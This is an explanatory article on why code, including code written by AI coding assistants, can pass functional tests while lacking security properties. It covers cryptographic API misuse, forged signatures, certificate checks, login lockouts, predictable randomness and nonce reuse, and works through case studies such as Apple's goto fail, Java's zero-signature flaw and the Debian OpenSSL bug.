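# AI-generated code that passes its tests but lacks security properties

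## What can code lack when all its tests pass?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write code from descriptions in ordinary language. A user who asks for a program that encrypts files will usually get one, and can confirm that in a minute by running it. But the program also has to withstand attackers, and running it normally shows very little about whether it can. The program may scramble every file and restore it perfectly while using a secret key that anyone with a copy of the program could find.

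Security engineers wrote about this gap in the 1990s, and researchers have since measured it in phone apps, answers on programmers' forums and the output of language models. Much of that work concerns cryptography, the techniques that keep messages secret and show whether they are genuine. Cryptographic libraries come with fairly exact rules for safe use, so researchers can tell with some confidence whether code breaks one, even though code that does so generally still runs normally.

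### What a passed test establishes

A functional test checks whether a program gives the required result on chosen inputs. To test a function that sorts names, a programmer gives it a few names out of order and compares the output with the correct order. A match shows that the function sorted those names correctly. People then reasonably infer that it will also work on users' inputs, because those inputs resemble the tested ones and users encounter the remaining faults only occasionally and by chance.

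That reasoning fails for a security property, which is a guarantee that must hold even when someone is trying to break it. An attacker chooses the inputs and has reason to pick ones that no ordinary user would send. *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (Schneier, 1997) gives the example of a safe, whose owner can confirm that it opens to the right combination without learning whether it would resist a safecracker. *Security in the Real World* (Schneier, 1999) draws a contrast with safety engineering. Safety engineers prepare for random faults, while security engineers prepare for an opponent who picks the worst part to break and the worst moment to break it, and who can do it again. An attacker who knows which input triggers a fault can cause it every time, even if ordinary use would trigger it only once in a billion runs.

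In the 1999 talk, Schneier also illustrated the problem by comparing a word processor with an encryption product. Someone who wants to know whether a word processor prints can press the button and look at the paper. With an encryption product, a user can watch it encrypt and decrypt a file and know that it works, without knowing whether it is secure. Schneier went further and held that no amount of beta testing, meaning trial use by ordinary people before release, will find a security flaw. That is too strong if taken literally, since customers do sometimes stumble on other customers' records. But he was right about what trial use is good for, which is finding where a product fails to do its job when people use it as its makers intended.

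*Testing for Software Security* (Thompson and Whittaker, 2002) compares a program's specification, which states what the program should do, with what it actually does. Ordinary bugs are failures to do something in the specification, as when a program should do A and B but does only A. Testers are good at finding these because they compare output with expectation. Security bugs tend to be things the program does beyond its specification. The paper's hypothetical example is a media player that plays every file correctly, and so passes its tests, but also writes an unencrypted copy to temporary storage, where a pirate can take it. A missing check also counts as extra behaviour, because a program that never verifies its messages will accept forged ones.

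Payment smart cards are an early example of products that passed functional tests but failed hostile ones. *Software security testing* (Potter and McGraw, 2004) describes two automated test suites for cards that run small programs called applets. The first suite exercised the cards' commands and cryptographic functions, and most cards passed all of it. The second loaded hostile applets, which engineers had written after working out where the design was likely to go wrong, and every card failed some part of it. Several cards mishandled transactions that the engineers had aborted, nested inside one another or never completed. On a card that stores money, such a fault could let a buyer take the goods while the balance returned to its old value. Potter and McGraw don't report how many cards were tested, and they had helped to build tests of this kind, so the result can't be used to estimate how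 common such flaws were. But the cards' makers had tested their security features diligently and still missed these faults.

Adding security tests can reveal some missing security properties. A security test runs an attack or a malformed input against a program and checks for the harmful effect. For example, a programmer can write a few lines that alter one byte of an encrypted message and expect an error. But somebody has to think of the attack first, and Potter and McGraw observed that ordinary quality-assurance staff find this hard, because it requires thinking like an attacker and because the signs of a successful attack are often faint. Each security test also covers only the attack it runs. The essay *Why Computers Are Insecure* points out that a security review cannot show a product to be secure, just as functional testing cannot prove the absence of bugs.

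### The vocabulary of cryptography

A *key* is a secret value, often 16 or 32 random bytes, that controls encryption. Only someone who holds it can turn the scrambled message back into the original. Cryptographers assume that the attacker may already know the algorithm, as the University of Waterloo's slides *part 1 crypto basics* explain, so the secrecy depends entirely on the key.

The standard cipher, AES, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. An *encryption mode* is the procedure for applying it to a longer message. In the simplest mode, electronic code book (ECB), equal blocks of the message become equal blocks of scrambled text, so patterns in the message remain visible. ECB still decrypts correctly. *Symmetric encryption*, a page in the documentation of the Python library cryptography, warns against using it. Better modes mix in a value that changes with each message. In many of them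 this value is a *nonce*, short for "number used once", which a program must never use twice with the same key. The nonce need not be secret and is usually sent with the message.

Encryption alone hides a message but doesn't show whether someone has changed it. A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag used to detect changes. The sender computes it from the message with a secret key, and the recipient computes it again and compares the two. *Authenticated encryption* combines encryption with a MAC, so that decryption yields either the original message or an error. A common form is AES-GCM, which adds a 16-byte tag to each message.

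A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a hash function computes from data of any length. Nobody can feasibly recover a long random value from its hash. Passwords are easier to recover because people choose guessable ones and ordinary hash functions are fast, so a thief with a stolen table of hashes can try enormous numbers of guesses. *Password-based key derivation* slows the thief down by mixing each password with a *salt*, a random value that differs from user to user, so that the thief cannot test one guess against everybody at once. It also repeats the computation many thousands of times, and the number of repetitions is the *iteration count*. A login function that uses the same salt for everybody and an iteration count of one still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones.

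A *digital signature* serves the same purpose as a MAC when the two sides share no secret. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as the address of a bank's website. Programs check certificates so that their users reach the bank and not an impostor with their own key pair.

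Few programmers write their own cryptography. They call a library through its *API* (application programming interface), the set of functions it offers to other programs. Cryptographic API misuse means calling a cryptographic library in a way that runs correctly but loses the protection it offers. Systems with this flaw may use excellent ciphers, but *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*, an essay based on experience breaking such systems, describes how they "void the warranty" of their cryptography.

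The *Common Weakness Enumeration*, or CWE, is a public catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Researchers use the catalogue's numbers as labels, so "CWE-321" means a cryptographic key fixed in the program's code. *Static analysis* means checking a program's code for faults without running it. MITRE's *CWE-321* explains that a typical tool builds a model of how data moves through the code and searches that model for risky patterns. Such tools miss some instances of a weakness and report others that don't exist.

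### Four functions and one test

Suppose a user asks for one function to encrypt a message and another to decrypt it. The natural test is a round trip, which encrypts a message, decrypts the result and compares it with the original. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008), the internet standard that defines a common interface for authenticated encryption, suggests this test for algorithms that use randomness when they encrypt. Their output differs from one run to the next, so a tester has no fixed answer to compare it with. Four versions of the user's program might look like this.

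| Version | Does decrypting return the message? | What the version loses |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated encryption with a random key and a fresh nonce for each message | Yes | Nothing |
| The same, with one fixed nonce for all messages | Yes | Secrecy of the messages that share the nonce, and all protection against forgery under that key |
| Encryption without a MAC | Yes | Any warning that someone has altered or invented a message, and in many settings secrecy as well |
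| Authenticated encryption with the key written into the source code | Yes | Secrecy and protection against forgery, towards anyone who can read the code or extract the key from the finished program |

The Python library's documentation contains two of the four. An example in *Symmetric encryption* uses AES in CBC mode with no MAC, and an example in *Authenticated encryption* uses AES-GCM with a fresh nonce. Both encrypt "a secret message", decrypt it and print the result, so a reader who saw only the output could not tell which example detects tampering.

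A line of algebra shows why the test has to come out this way. Write Enc(K, N, P) for the encryption of message P with key K and nonce N, and Dec for decryption. A correct implementation satisfies the following for every K, N and P:

Dec(K, N, Enc(K, N, P)) = P

The round trip checks this equation for a few messages, but the equation includes none of the conditions for security. McGrew requires that the program generate K at random or in a way indistinguishable from random, that N differ on each encryption under the same K, and that a secure algorithm return a failure, with high probability, for inputs that an attacker crafted without the key. The equation holds for every key, even a publicly known one, and for every nonce, even one of all zeros that the program has used many times before. It also applies only to encrypted text that Enc produced, so it doesn't cover forgeries.

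More testing of the same sort would therefore not help. Even a proof that the equation holds for every possible message would not distinguish the four versions. The published test cases for AES-GCM are useful for catching a faulty implementation of the algorithm, but they would not distinguish the versions either. Each test case supplies its own key and nonce and compares the output with a known answer, so it doesn't check where the finished program will get its key and nonce.

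The three defective versions fail in different ways. The version with a fixed nonce encrypts its first message as safely as the sound version does, but becomes insecure when it encrypts a second, different message under the same key. A compiler, the tool that translates source code into a runnable program, does not catch this mistake. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, point out that the type system of the Rust programming language checks the length of a key and a nonce before the program runs, but the programmer must ensure that the nonce is different for each call.

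In the version without a MAC, an attacker who cannot read the messages can still forge new ones that the program will decrypt. The Python library's authenticated functions would raise an error on a forged message, but the round-trip test never triggers that error because it decrypts only what the program has just encrypted.

The version with the key in its source may use a secure cipher, a fresh nonce for each encryption and a working authentication tag. McGrew notes that authenticated encryption does not solve the problems of generating and managing keys. Everyone who receives the source also receives the key, and the owner cannot change the key without changing the program. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation for this weakness as high.

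In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such pairs for a benchmark of 150 cryptographic programming tasks, each with a secure reference program and a vulnerable one. They made each vulnerable program by changing the secure one as little as possible to introduce the flaw while keeping the function intact. They included a task only if such an edit was possible, so the size of the benchmark doesn't indicate how often real code is vulnerable. But the tasks cover password storage, signatures, certificate checks and random numbers as well as encryption, so the pattern in the four functions is unlikely to be peculiar to the round trip.

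### Kinds of property that ordinary tests miss

The properties that slip past functional tests fall roughly into four kinds:

- A refusal that normal inputs never trigger, such as the error that decryption should raise for an altered message.
- A property of where secret values come from: a key from a secure random generator and a key that a programmer typed in are both just bytes once the program runs.
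- A property that shows only when someone compares runs, such as a nonce that repeats from one message to the next, or a running time that varies with a secret.
- An unstated policy, meaning a rule about who may do or see what that the request for the code never mentions, such as that one customer may not open another's invoices.

These categories overlap. For example, a program that always starts its random generator from the same number has a problem with the origin of its keys, but an observer can also notice the problem by comparing two runs. The unstated policy is somewhat different from the rest. A competent reviewer can look up the rule that nonces must not repeat, which applies to every program that uses AES-GCM, but no manual contains the rule about invoices. The reviewer and the programmer, whether human or AI, have to guess that rule from the program's purpose or ask the program's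 owners.

### Who does the checking

The person who asked for a program is often the only one who checks it, and they check it by trying it out. Someone who cannot read code has little alternative. This is Schneier's beta test with a single tester, and it misses the same problems. People who can read code may miss them too, because the difference between a secure version and a broken one may be a single line that looks harmless. Manolov and colleagues argue that developers cannot reliably tell secure output from insecure output without expert review.

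Software companies and researchers rely heavily on test suites, stored collections of tests that run automatically, to check code. These suites mostly cover what someone asked the program to do. The same is true of the problem sets researchers have long used to rank models at programming. Elsayed and colleagues note that two of the best known, HumanEval and MBPP, mainly assess whether code works. The usual score on such sets is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests.

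Manolov and colleagues argue against using pass@k to measure security. Pass@k makes sense when a developer can identify an attempt that works, and tests make this possible for functional faults. But suppose a model writes ten encryption functions that all pass the round-trip test, and nine of them use a fixed nonce. The functional score is perfect, but the developer has no way to tell which function is sound, so a random choice will be insecure nine times in ten. Manolov and colleagues therefore measure the share of all generated programs that have at least one vulnerability, reasoning that an attacker needs only one.

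Coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write, run and revise code over many steps, increasingly check their own work. An agent often writes both the program and its tests, basing them on the same interpretation of the request. If the agent overlooks the need to reject forged messages, the program will lack that check, the test suite will lack a test for it, and every test will pass. Human programmers who test their own work run the same risk, which is one reason careful teams have someone else do the testing. An agent can write a security test, whether or not it is told to. But it revises its code mostly when a test fails, and a missing check doesn't make any of the existing tests fail.

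## Why do tests miss absent authentication and verification?

Authentication code has to refuse things. A program that checks signatures must turn away forgeries, and a login page must turn away people who don't know the password. Write V(x) for the program's verdict on an input x. The code is correct if two conditions hold:

V(x) = accept, for every genuine x

V(x) = reject, for every x that an attacker could feasibly make up

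Tests that use only valid inputs check whether a function accepts them, but not whether it rejects invalid ones. A function that always returns "accept" will pass every such test. It may even do better on them than a real check, which can have a bug that makes it reject a valid input.

Wheeler (2014), in *The Apple goto fail vulnerability*, recommends *negative testing*, which checks that a program rejects bad inputs. Wheeler calls tests that show only good inputs working "mostly useless for security". But a tester can try only a few of the enormous number of inputs that a program should reject. This limit matters less when a missing check lets through almost any altered input than when it lets through only one peculiar value, or only a valid request from the wrong person.

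### Encryption without a MAC

The reason why a program without a MAC decrypts altered messages is easiest to see in counter mode, a common encryption mode. The sender's program uses the key and the nonce to produce a stream of random-looking bits, S, and flips each bit of the message P wherever the stream has a 1. This operation is called exclusive or and written ⊕, so the encrypted message is C = P ⊕ S. The recipient's program produces the same stream and flips the same bits back. If someone along the way flips a further set of bits, D, the recipient gets

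(C ⊕ D) ⊕ S = P ⊕ D

which is the original message with exactly those bits changed. No step of this computation can fail, because every string of bits is the encryption of some message. An attacker who knows where a payment order holds the amount can therefore change the amount without knowing the key.

In CBC mode, if someone changes one encrypted block, that block decrypts to nonsense and the chosen bits flip in the next one. Programs that use CBC also pad the last block to its full length, and an altered message sometimes causes an error because the padding is malformed. A programmer might mistake this error for protection, but changes to the earlier blocks of a long message don't affect the padding.

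A short security test that alters an encrypted message and expects an error will expose a missing MAC. In counter mode, the test can change any bit, so the tester doesn't need to know much about attacks. Even so, authentication failures were the most common finding in CIPHER, the benchmark by Manolov and colleagues.

### Signature checks that accept forgeries

The "goto fail" bug, which Apple fixed in February 2014, was in the company's implementation of TLS (formerly SSL), the protocol behind "https" addresses. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends its certificate. In several variants of TLS, it also sends a temporary key for the connection, signed with the private key that belongs to the certificate. The certificate is public and anyone can send a copy of it, so only the signature shows that the temporary key came from the bank.

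Adam Langley, who worked on Google's browser, explained the faulty lines in ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014). Apple's function prepared the data for the signature check in several steps. After each step, a "goto fail" line sent the program to the function's exit if an error had occurred. One of these lines was repeated by mistake, and the second copy ran even when no error had occurred. The program therefore jumped to the exit before it had checked the signature, while its error variable still held zero, which meant success. The function approved every signature, and an impostor could even leave the signature out.

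Apple's "goto fail" bug did not break connections to honest servers. Wheeler cites a former Apple programmer who said that the company relied too much on employees' use of its own products to find faults. Employees mostly connect to honest servers. The bug stayed in Apple's products for seventeen months, according to *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (Bland, 2014). A TLS connection with the right certificates but a signature from the wrong key exposes it. Langley set up a public website that offered such a connection, and any browser that loaded the page had the bug.

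Langley and Bland differ on how hard it would have been to find the bug with a test. Langley thought it difficult because the signature comes so late in the opening exchange that a tester needs a complete second implementation of TLS, one that can be set to break the protocol's rules. Google's Chromium project had such a tool, and Langley still couldn't recall a test for this case. Bland, a former Google programmer, moved the sequence of steps into a separate function and wrote six small tests for it. In one, every step succeeds, and in each of the others a different step fails. With Apple's duplicated line in place, five of the six tests still pass, including the one in which every step succeeds. Only the test in which the last step fails exposes the bug. Bland already knew about the bug, but the tests are short and a careful programmer could have written them without that knowledge. Apple's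 repair deleted the extra line, and Bland found no new test in the published code.

Wheeler also recommends *coverage analysis*, which records which lines of a program run during its tests. The lines after Apple's second jump never ran, so coverage analysis would have revealed them even if every test input was valid. But it can't reveal a check that nobody wrote, because the program has no line for that check that could be recorded as not run.

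Java had a flaw of this second sort. Madden (2022) reported in *CVE-2022-21449*, a post named after the flaw's number in the public register of vulnerabilities, that recent versions of Java accepted a blank signature for any message and any public key. In ECDSA, the signature scheme involved, a signature is two numbers, r and s. The verifying program computes a value from r, s, the public key and a hash of the message, and accepts the signature if that value equals r.

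The computation uses the inverse of s, which is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by s. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime n, meaning that only the remainder after division by n counts. Java calculated the inverse with a standard shortcut:

s⁻¹ = sⁿ⁻² mod n

The shortcut gives the correct inverse for every s except zero, which has no inverse. For zero, it returns zero. If r and s are both zero, the program multiplies everything that depends on the message and the key by zero, then compares zero with zero and accepts. ECDSA prevents this by requiring the program to check first that r and s are at least 1. Java's developers had left out that check and a later one that would also have caught the blank signature.

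The flaw arrived with Java 15, whose developers replaced an older C++ implementation with a new one in Java (Böck, 2022, *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check*). Both versions accepted genuine signatures. An ordinary negative test would also have passed, because the comparison still worked for normal values of r and s, so Java would have rejected a genuine signature altered at random. Revealing the flaw required a signature made of zeros. When Madden ran Project Wycheproof, Google's collection of test inputs for known attacks on cryptographic code, against Java 17, the tests exposed the flaw at once. Oracle, which maintains Java, released a fix in April 2022, five months after Madden's report, and rated the severity 7.5 out of 10. Madden's employer, ForgeRock, rated it 10 because so many of the login systems it worked with relied on these signatures.

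A similar but milder omission occurred in elliptic, a JavaScript library. Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) reports that the library never checked whether s was smaller than n. Since the arithmetic is modulo n, s and s + n have the same effect, so anyone who has seen one valid signature can make a second one for the same message. The attacker can't sign a new message this way, but two programs may disagree about whether the second signature is valid, which can break systems whose participants must agree. The input that exposes the flaw is a genuine signature with n added to s, which few testers would think to try. Collections of inputs that a program must reject, such as Wycheproof, are useful for this reason. The copy of Wycheproof in Google's library BoringSSL now includes entries labelled with the number of the Java flaw.

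### Certificates for the wrong server

Apple's and Java's mistakes were inside cryptographic code, but programmers who only use such code can lose its protection through a single setting. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) examined how programs other than web browsers check the certificates of the servers they connect to. A program has to make at least two checks. The *chain-of-trust* check confirms that the certificate traces back to a recognised certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns a public key. The *hostname* check confirms that the certificate belongs to the server the program meant to reach.

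The researchers diverted each program's connections to their own attack server, which presented three certificates that a correct program should refuse. The server had signed two of them itself, one with the right name and one with a wrong name. A real authority had issued the third, but for an unrelated domain. Many programs failed, including Amazon's Java library for its cloud service, payment code from Amazon and PayPal, and the Chase bank's Android app. Someone controlling a Wi-Fi access point could have used the Chase flaw to collect customers' login details.

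In April 2012, PayPal released a fix for a payment library that had turned off both certificate checks in cURL, a popular tool for fetching data from servers. The new version set both options to "true", but the correct value for the hostname option was 2, which was also the default. cURL converted "true" to 1, which made it check only that the certificate contained a name, not that the name matched. Lynx, a text-based browser, checked the name properly but accepted certificates that no authority had issued, because its programmers had misunderstood the return values of a TLS library. Going by the paper's description of the code, the two programs would have responded as follows.

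| Certificate | PayPal's library after the repair | Lynx | A correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Self-signed, wrong name | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Self-signed, right name | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| From a real authority, wrong name | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

Both programs handle the genuine certificate correctly. They also reject the most obvious fake, because it fails both checks and each program still performs one of them. A tester who tried only those two certificates would have concluded that both programs were sound. PayPal's flaw appears only with a properly issued certificate for someone else's domain, and Lynx's only with a self-signed certificate that has the right name.

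Georgiev and colleagues thought that proper testing during development should have uncovered most of the flaws they found. But they also found developers who had turned off certificate validation, sometimes for testing. A company's internal test server often has a self-signed certificate, so a correct program refuses to connect to it and the functional test fails. Turning off the check makes the test pass, and the check may stay off in the released product.

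### Logins with no limit on guessing

A login page seems easier to test, since any programmer will think of trying a wrong password. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied login systems written by five AI coding assistants: Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex, and GitHub Copilot with two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The plainest of the four prompts requested a small web application with registration and login pages and a dashboard for logged-in users. It asked for "production-ready" code but didn't mention security.

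The researchers first read each program against a checklist they had compiled from the US government's digital identity guidelines and from web-security recommendations. Then they ran the programs on their own machines and attacked them. They sent long lists of passwords to the login page and submitted forged requests. They also copied *session cookies*, the secrets that browsers send with each request to keep users logged in, and tried them in a second browser.

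With the plain prompt, the assistants usually produced working registration and login pages. All five kept users' input separate from database commands, which blocks SQL injection attacks. But none of the programs locked an account after repeated wrong passwords or ended an inactive user's session. Four lacked protection against *cross-site request forgery*, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Copilot with the older Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, also stored passwords with an ordinary fast hash. Detailed security guidance and repeated requests for self-review improved the results.

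A programmer who tried the right password and then a wrong one would have seen all of these programs respond correctly. To find the missing lockout, a tester has to send many wrong passwords followed by the right one, and check that the program refuses it. To find the missing time limit, the tester has to leave a session idle, or change the program's clock, and then send a request with the session's cookie. A single request cannot reveal either flaw, because whether the program should refuse it depends on what happened before.

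Some of the study's findings are firmer than others. The published results give one verdict for each combination of assistant and prompt, so they can't show how often an assistant would repeat an omission. The cookie test counted a program as vulnerable if a copied cookie worked in another browser, a standard that a great many ordinary websites would fail. The paper's description of the forged-request test mentions a password-change page, which the prompt hadn't requested. In a program with little more than login and logout, a forged request could do only limited harm until somebody added more functions. The missing lockout is harder to excuse, because attackers routinely run automated guessing against login pages and all five assistants omitted a lockout.

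### Requests for somebody else's records

After a program identifies a user, it still has to check what that user may see. Suppose a shop's website lets customers view their invoices. The natural test is to log in as a customer and open one of that customer's invoices, which works whether or not the program compares the invoice's owner with the person logged in. To expose a missing comparison, the tester has to log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice. The tester must also know that the shop wants this request refused, and this policy is often unstated.

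A missing rule of this kind exposed nearly all the data of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. Its founder had said, "I didn't write a single line of code", and credited AI with building the site. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that the site sent to every browser.

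The visible key was a type that Supabase, the database provider, designed to be public. Its customers are supposed to add *row-level security*, a set of database rules about which entries each user may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules in force. When the researchers requested the names and secret keys of some agents without logging in, the database returned the keys. A protected database would have returned an empty list or an error. The exposed data included 1.5 million secret keys, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations. Anyone who held one of the secret keys could take over an agent's account.

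None of this stopped agents from posting and voting as usual. The founder's statement is the main evidence that AI wrote the code, and we can't tell from this case whether a human programmer in the same hurry would have remembered the rules. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other "vibe-coded" applications, which people build by describing what they want to an AI. Nagli gave no count in that remark, and Wiz sells security products.

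The repair took several rounds. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31, and within two hours the site had blocked access to the tables with the most sensitive data. About an hour later, Wiz's researchers found that anyone could still edit posts and confirmed this by changing one. Moltbook blocked editing, and the researchers then found more exposed tables, including one with over 29,000 email addresses. The site secured the last exposed table just over three hours after Wiz's first message.

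## Why do tests miss predictable keys, nonces and random numbers?

A tester can expose the flaws described so far by sending a request that the program should reject, such as one with a forged signature or another customer's invoice number, but no request exposes a predictable key. A program using such a key still encrypts correctly and rejects forgeries from anyone who lacks the key. A tester also can't tell from the key's 16 bytes whether the program generated them in a way an attacker could predict.

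Python has two standard modules for random values. The "random" module suits simulations and games. It computes each number from an internal state by fixed arithmetic, and an observer who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can work out the state and every number that will follow. The "secrets" module takes its bytes from the operating system's *cryptographically secure random number generator*, meaning one whose next output nobody can feasibly predict from its earlier outputs.

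Suppose a website needs a code of 32 hexadecimal digits for each password-reset link. A programmer can generate these codes with either module. A test can check that each code has 32 valid digits and that a million codes contain no duplicates, and codes from both modules will pass. Only the source code shows which module the programmer called. The wrong choice does occur in practice. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found 17 weak generators in 3,032 ChatGPT conversations with random-number code.

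### Output that only looks random

Hashing a counter gives a simple example. A programmer starts a counter at 1, hashes it with the standard function SHA-256 whenever the program needs a key, and then adds one. The first three results begin like this:

| Counter | First 16 digits of the hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |
| 2 | d4735e3a265e16ee |
| 3 | 4e07408562bedb8b |

Statistical tests would find no pattern in a million values made by hashing a counter, because a good hash function produces very different outputs even from neighbouring inputs. But anyone who knows that the counter began at 1 can reproduce the whole list. Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker (2005), in *Randomness Requirements for Security*, give a similar example, in which AES encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a constant key. They also describe the opposite case, in which someone rolls a die and stores each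 result as a text character. The file will do badly on statistical tests, although nobody could have predicted the rolls.

Keeping a generator's starting value, or *seed*, secret helps only if an attacker would have to try very many possible seeds. Eastlake and colleagues describe a system whose 128-bit keys come from a known generator with an 8-bit seed. An attacker can run the generator with every possible seed and get 256 keys, one of which must be right, however long the keys are.

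Even a large number of possible keys can mislead if some are much likelier than others. Eastlake and colleagues therefore recommend a measure called min-entropy:

min-entropy = −log₂(probability of the most likely value)

A generator might output zero half the time and a random 128-bit value otherwise. Its Shannon entropy, the usual measure, is an average over all the values and comes to about 64 bits, which seems high. Its min-entropy is one bit, because an attacker who guesses zero will be right half the time.

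### What statistical test suites can show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known collection of statistical tests for randomness, SP 800-22. Its 15 tests typically take a million bits of a generator's output. One compares the number of ones with the number of zeros, and another measures the lengths of runs of identical bits. Each test gives the probability that truly random bits would look at least as uneven. A generator with a stuck bit or a strong bias will fail.

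NIST never presented passing its tests as proof of security. In the abstract of the 2010 version, Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) call the tests a possible first step and warn that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", the study of how to break ciphers. Saarinen (2022) reports in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that companies and researchers have nevertheless offered passing results as their only evidence that a generator is fit for cryptography.

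Saarinen examined the example generators described in the NIST document. They all pass the tests, but none is fit for modern cryptography. One has an internal state of only 31 bits, or about two billion possibilities. Another outputs its whole state, so anyone who has seen one block can calculate the next. In a third, one byte recurs every 1,024 bytes, a statistical regularity that the suite does not detect. Saarinen also points out that a good physical source of noise would generally fail the tests, because raw noise is rarely uniform and engineers have to process it before use.

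Saarinen wanted NIST to withdraw the document as harmful. NIST (2022) decided to revise it instead and said the new version would reject the suite's use "for assessing cryptographic random number generators". The news list on NIST's *Random Bit Generation RBG* page, last updated in December 2025, doesn't include a revised version. As alternatives to the suite, Saarinen proposes examining the design, checking the algorithm against known answers, and modeling the physical source that supplies the seed. An ordinary programmer can't do most of that, but can call the operating system's generator, whose designers have already done this work.

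### One nonce for two messages

In many encryption modes a nonce may be predictable, as long as it never repeats under the same key. Counter mode, which AES-GCM uses internally, shows why. A program that uses the same key and nonce for two messages, P₁ and P₂, combines both with the same stream S:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The stream cancels out, and with it everything that the key contributed. Here is the calculation for two one-letter messages, "Y" and "N":

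| | First message | Second message | The two combined with ⊕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 01011001 (Y) | 01001110 (N) | 00010111 |
| Stream | 10110010 | 10110010 | 00000000 |
| Encrypted | 11101011 | 11111100 | 00010111 |

An eavesdropper sees only the bottom row. Its combined value is the same as the top row's, so someone who learns that the first answer was "Y" can combine "Y" with that value to get "N". With longer messages, a familiar greeting or fixed header in one reveals the matching part of the other. In AES-GCM, as Elsayed and colleagues explain, an attacker can also recover the key used for authentication tags and then forge messages.

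Tests that encrypt a message and then decrypt it miss a fixed nonce, however many a tester runs, because each message still decrypts correctly. The tester has to compare the encrypted messages with one another. If the program encrypts the same message twice and both outputs are identical, the nonce is fixed.

That comparison is easy, but it misses a nonce that repeats later. A program might count up from zero and start again at zero whenever the server restarts. Or it might randomize only four bytes of each nonce, which gives a 50% chance of a repeat within about 77,000 messages. A test suite that encrypts a few dozen messages in one session won't detect either problem.

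A program can reuse a nonce even if it gets the nonce from a secure generator. One of the AI-written Rust programs that Elsayed and colleagues examined generated a nonce securely but then used it for two encryption calls. Both calls encrypted the same text, so comparing the ciphertexts would reveal only that the messages match. If someone adapted the program to encrypt two different texts, the comparison would reveal more. Nonce reuse can also allow an attacker to forge messages.

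### Fixed keys, fixed salts and low iteration counts

Another program in the same study hard-coded its key as the text "an example very very secret key." Including the full stop, the text is exactly 32 bytes, the length the cipher requires, so it passes the compiler's length check.

A fixed salt or a low iteration count also doesn't change a login page's answers, but it matters once a thief has the stored values. If a million users share one salt, those with the same password have the same stored value, and the thief can test a guess against all of them with one computation. With a different salt for each user, the same test would take a million computations. A thief whose hardware manages a billion repetitions per second can try a billion guesses per second at an iteration count of one, but only 10,000 at a count of 100,000. The only difference users might notice is that the low count logs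 them in slightly faster, which a programmer who measures speed may prefer.

Each of these faults has a simple check:

| Fault | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Fixed nonce | Encrypt one message twice and see whether the outputs are identical |
| Fixed key | Install the program twice and see whether one copy can decrypt the other's files |
| Fixed salt | Give two accounts the same password and see whether the stored values are identical |
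| Low iteration count | Read the setting, or time one computation |

The first three checks work because the value never changes, so they would not catch a program that derives its key from the time of installation. Two installations would have different keys, but an attacker who knew the week of installation could try the key for every second of it, about 600,000 possibilities.

### Keys from too small a set

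A flaw of this kind affected a large part of the internet between 2006 and 2008. The maintainers of Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, removed code from the random number generator in OpenSSL, the library that many Debian programs use for cryptography. *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* recounts that they removed it because Valgrind and Purify, two tools that look for memory errors, produced warnings about it. The change silenced the warnings but also disabled the step that mixed unpredictable data into the generator.

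*When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) describes the effect of the change. When programs gave the generator blocks of unpredictable bytes, it mixed in only the length of each block and ignored the contents. Almost the only input that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program. Heninger's slides, *Random number generation done wrong* (2017), list 294,912 possible keys for each key size, which is equivalent to a seed of about 18 bits. An attacker could generate the whole set in hours or days and use any affected server's public key to look up its private key.

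The keys were valid and worked with every other program. The generator usually produced a different key each time, because the process ID had changed. Comparing keys from many machines would have revealed the problem, but few people have enough keys to do this. If every possible key had been equally likely, a collection of about 640 would have had a 50% chance of containing two identical keys.

Debian released the faulty version on September 17, 2006, and announced the flaw almost twenty months later, on May 13, 2008, after Luciano Bello discovered it (both dates are from Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*). *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an account by someone who noticed the flaw before Bello, nearly a year before the announcement, but didn't report it.

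Even after the code was fixed, users had to replace every key that an affected machine had generated, including keys they had since copied to other systems. Weimer also advised them to treat any key for the DSA signature scheme as compromised if they had used it on such a machine, even if they had generated it elsewhere, because DSA needs a fresh secret random number for each signature. Yilek and colleagues began scanning more than 50,000 web servers four days after the announcement and found 751 with weak certificates. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that were vulnerable at the start had still not been fixed. Certificate authorities also kept issuing certificates for weak keys. According to Heninger's slides, 31,111 servers for SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, still had Debian's weak keys in 2013.

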